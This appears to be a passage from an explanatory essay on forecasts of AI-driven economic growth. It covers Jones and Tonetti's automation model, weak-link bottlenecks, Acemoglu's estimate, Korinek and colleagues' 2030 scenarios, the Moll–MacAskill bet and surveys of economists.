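Aghion, Jones and Jones, who re-examined Good's claim about ultraintelligent machines, made an earlier form of this argument in 2019. They showed that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold growth back even when machines do nearly everything else, but that growth can explode if machines do all the work in production and research. Their result depended on the fraction of tasks that machines do, which is hard to observe. Jones and Tonetti restate it in terms of spending shares, which statistical agencies publish.

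### How much past growth came from automation

To find out how automation affected growth in the past, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, tasks that people could in principle do and that the industry needed both in 1950 and today, such as assembling engines. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals. In American private business, the average share done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

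A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker improves little. A graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate in 1950. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Capital received 35% of income on average, so this advantage added about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. Everything else combined slightly reduced TFP growth, which totaled 1.2% a year.

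Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they had. Telephone exchanges and looms would have become almost free, but the economy would have depended more and more on the two-thirds of tasks that people did. On this account, growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks, because improving them at their old tasks soon stopped helping.

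The 87% figure changes only moderately with the elasticity, falling to 57% if σ is 0.1. It depends far more on the chatbot's dates. If machines took over tasks at half the speed ChatGPT reported, their yearly advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation would explain almost none of the growth. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times. Repeating them will show how much the answers vary, but it won't reveal an error the chatbot makes every time, such as dating a machine's arrival from its first use instead of its general use.

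### Two simulations of future automation

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. In their model, new ideas improve machines, firms give the better machines more tasks, and output rises. A fixed share of the larger output pays for more research, in which machines also do a growing share of the tasks. Ideas get harder to find about as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy. The two simulations differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

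| | Past pace of the whole economy | Past pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result by 2060 | Incomes 13% above the old trend | Incomes without limit |

Growth speeds up in both cases through ordinary automation. Neither simulation includes a machine that designs its successor by itself, and human engineers could keep making the important decisions for decades. This supports the conclusion from the four-sector model that such machines aren't strictly necessary for acceleration. But incomes become infinite only once machines do practically every task, and by then they would be doing the research too.

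If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that may stay human for a long time include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. At the economy's past pace of automation, growth would look the same for about 75 years whether or not such tasks remained, so nobody could tell until then.

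The date of 2060 is better read as an estimate that the explosion would come about 40 years after machines everywhere began to improve as fast as computers have. The year itself shouldn't be taken literally, because the computer-industry simulation starts around 2020 and has incomes growing 4.2% a year from the beginning, which hasn't happened.

The slower simulation is also less certain to accelerate than it looks. Growth explodes only if a number that plays the same role as the sum in the four-sector model exceeds 1. This number is 2.06 at the computer industry's pace and 0.95 at the whole economy's. At 0.95, growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year, provided that the population keeps growing by 1% a year. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's, the paper's approximate formula would give about 0.57, and growth would slow from today's rate to 1.3% a year in the long run.

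### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought say they think AI could bring a century or more of technological progress within a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year. The computing available to run AI systems grew 2.5-fold a year, and each year's improvements let the same computing do about ten times as much work. By their calculation, once AI's research effort matches that of all human researchers, total research effort would grow hundreds of times as fast as it does now.

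Research effort growing at 4% a year rises about 50-fold in a century. Under the ideas production function with λ at 1, fitting that century's advances into ten years would take ten times as much effort at every stage, so effort would have to jump to ten times today's level and then reach 500 times by the end of the decade. If AI's contribution kept growing 25-fold a year, it would cover the 500-fold rise in about two years. With λ at 0.5, effort would have to rise 5,000-fold, which would take less than three years. Diminishing returns to ideas are therefore not the main obstacle to the forecast, at least while those trends last.

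Weak links are a much bigger obstacle, because research needs experiments as well as thinking. Suppose that thinking and experiments each make up half the cost of research, and σ is 0.5. Unlimited thinking would then only double research effort. Unless laboratories and equipment multiplied as well, even the initial tenfold jump would require thinking to make up 90% of the cost, and a 500-fold rise would require 99.8%.

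A natural reply is that capable machines would remove the weak links themselves. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. A machine that could do any cognitive task would make that decision too. It could also design experiments that need less equipment, and robots could run them at night. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered production bottlenecks and eight other objections, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's once AI can broadly replace human labour.

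This reply is right about the end result, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines do everything. The dispute is about how long it will take to automate the last tasks. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, people will still do half of those tasks in about 41 years. At 4% a year, it takes about 17 years to reach that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse effectively assume that AI will automate tasks much faster than either rate. Past automation can't rule this out, because people had to design every machine for each new task, but a 25-fold yearly rise in thinking doesn't show that machines will take over physical tasks at anything like that speed.

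Even with weak links, growth can be very fast while machines are taking over work. Suppose machines take over 30% of all work, σ is 0.5 and the replaced workers are equally useful in all the remaining work. Output then roughly doubles. The doubling adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if it happens over 40 years, and about 20 if it happens over four. This may be why the simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives growth above 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. The six-year explosion in the four-sector model depends more on the other assumption, that extra machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work.

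### From a tenth of a point to 15% a year

Acemoglu's low forecast multiplies three quantities: the share of work that AI can affect, the part of that share that firms can profitably automate within ten years, and the saving on each task. He puts the first two at about a fifth and a quarter, so AI changes only about 5% of work. According to Jones and Tonetti, his method implies that AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. This tenfold gap does not require a deep disagreement, because the inputs multiply and making each about 2.2 times as large would be enough to produce it.

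Both estimates depend on what AI can do to existing work. In Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Acemoglu finds small gains because he assumes AI won't do new things. The objection has force, since a method that adds up savings on existing tasks would have missed most of the value of the telephone, but it doesn't supply an alternative number.

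Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) try to put the whole range into one model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published in September. They don't assign probabilities to the model's three scenarios. The dollar figures are in 2025 prices and come from Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*.

| Scenario | American GDP in 2030 | Gain over a world without AI |
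|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The model includes weak links, with σ at 0.5, so the difference from Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation comes mostly from how fast AI is assumed to take over work. Faster research contributes little, with the stock of ideas in 2030 only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because discoveries take decades to add up and research still depends on physical tasks.

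Self-improving machines may still matter to the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues choose AI's future abilities as an input, and they say this choice already includes any gains from AI improving itself. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce the explosive growth that other models do. It shows what very capable AI might do to the economy by 2030, but not whether building such AI requires machines that design their successors.

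Charles Jones worked on both the slow simulation and the extreme scenario. According to *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay, he has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, and the company approached him only after he had finished writing the essay. He places the likely future between business as usual and a large acceleration, and says that growth might exceed 5% a year if machines eventually take over nearly all the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents the essay as a case for small effects in the medium term.

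### Company leaders, economists and a bet

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list higher figures from other insiders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of 30% a year or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as 100% a year. Elon Musk expects American growth to double to more than 4% as early as next year, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026).

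These figures don't come from a shared model, and e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko* reports that Amodei has said there is no scientific way to calculate them. They are best treated as predictions of how capable AI will become, plus a guess about how that would affect the economy.

Moll and Imas accept most of the first part. They are "extremely bullish" on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be about twice the usual American rate. They therefore disagree with the insiders mostly about adoption and demand.

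The economist Ben Moll thinks five conditions would all have to hold for a growth explosion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). Automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the new output. No major cyber incident could destroy trust and investment, and AI would have to start improving itself through automated research. The spending condition again concerns the elasticity of substitution, this time in what customers buy. If legal advice becomes cheap and people buy only slightly more of it, law becomes a smaller part of the economy and further progress there adds less to growth.

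Moll thinks insiders extend what they see in their own industry to the whole economy. Similarly, according to the Korea Times, manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise output by 20% at most. With σ at 0.5 and workers staying where they are, the gain would be only 11%. But these figures hold only if AI doesn't do much in care, construction or hospitality, which people who expect capable robots deny.

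In August 2026, Moll and MacAskill bet on whether AI will cause explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll owes $40,000 if, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Otherwise MacAskill owes $10,000. Output is compared with its previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill should expect to gain if he thinks the chance is above 20%, and Moll if he thinks it is below. Someone who put it at 25% and someone who put it at 15% could both accept, so the bet doesn't require as much disagreement as company leaders' forecasts suggest.

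### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

The largest recent survey points to a small acceleration in growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, asked 69 leading economists, as well as AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public, about American growth around 2030. The median answer in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with official and private medium-run forecasts of about 2%. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before AI's most striking mathematical results, so some of the answers might be higher now.

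The survey also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, only the industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*. Economists and insiders disagreed even when assuming the same AI abilities, so better evidence about those abilities wouldn't by itself resolve their disagreement. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) likewise suggests that the two sides differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they start from. Economists start from 150 years of steady growth, while engineers start from a decade in which computing for AI multiplied every year.

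Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would manage certain tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, but didn't rely on them to predict growth. When the researchers put the median answers into their model, GDP in 2030 was about 8% higher than without AI. Nolan describes growth in the similar "substantial" scenario as twice its normal rate. Karger's participants from the general public gave 2.5% when asked directly for a growth rate. The samples and dates differ, but people may expect AI to change their work a great deal without expecting the growth statistics to change much.
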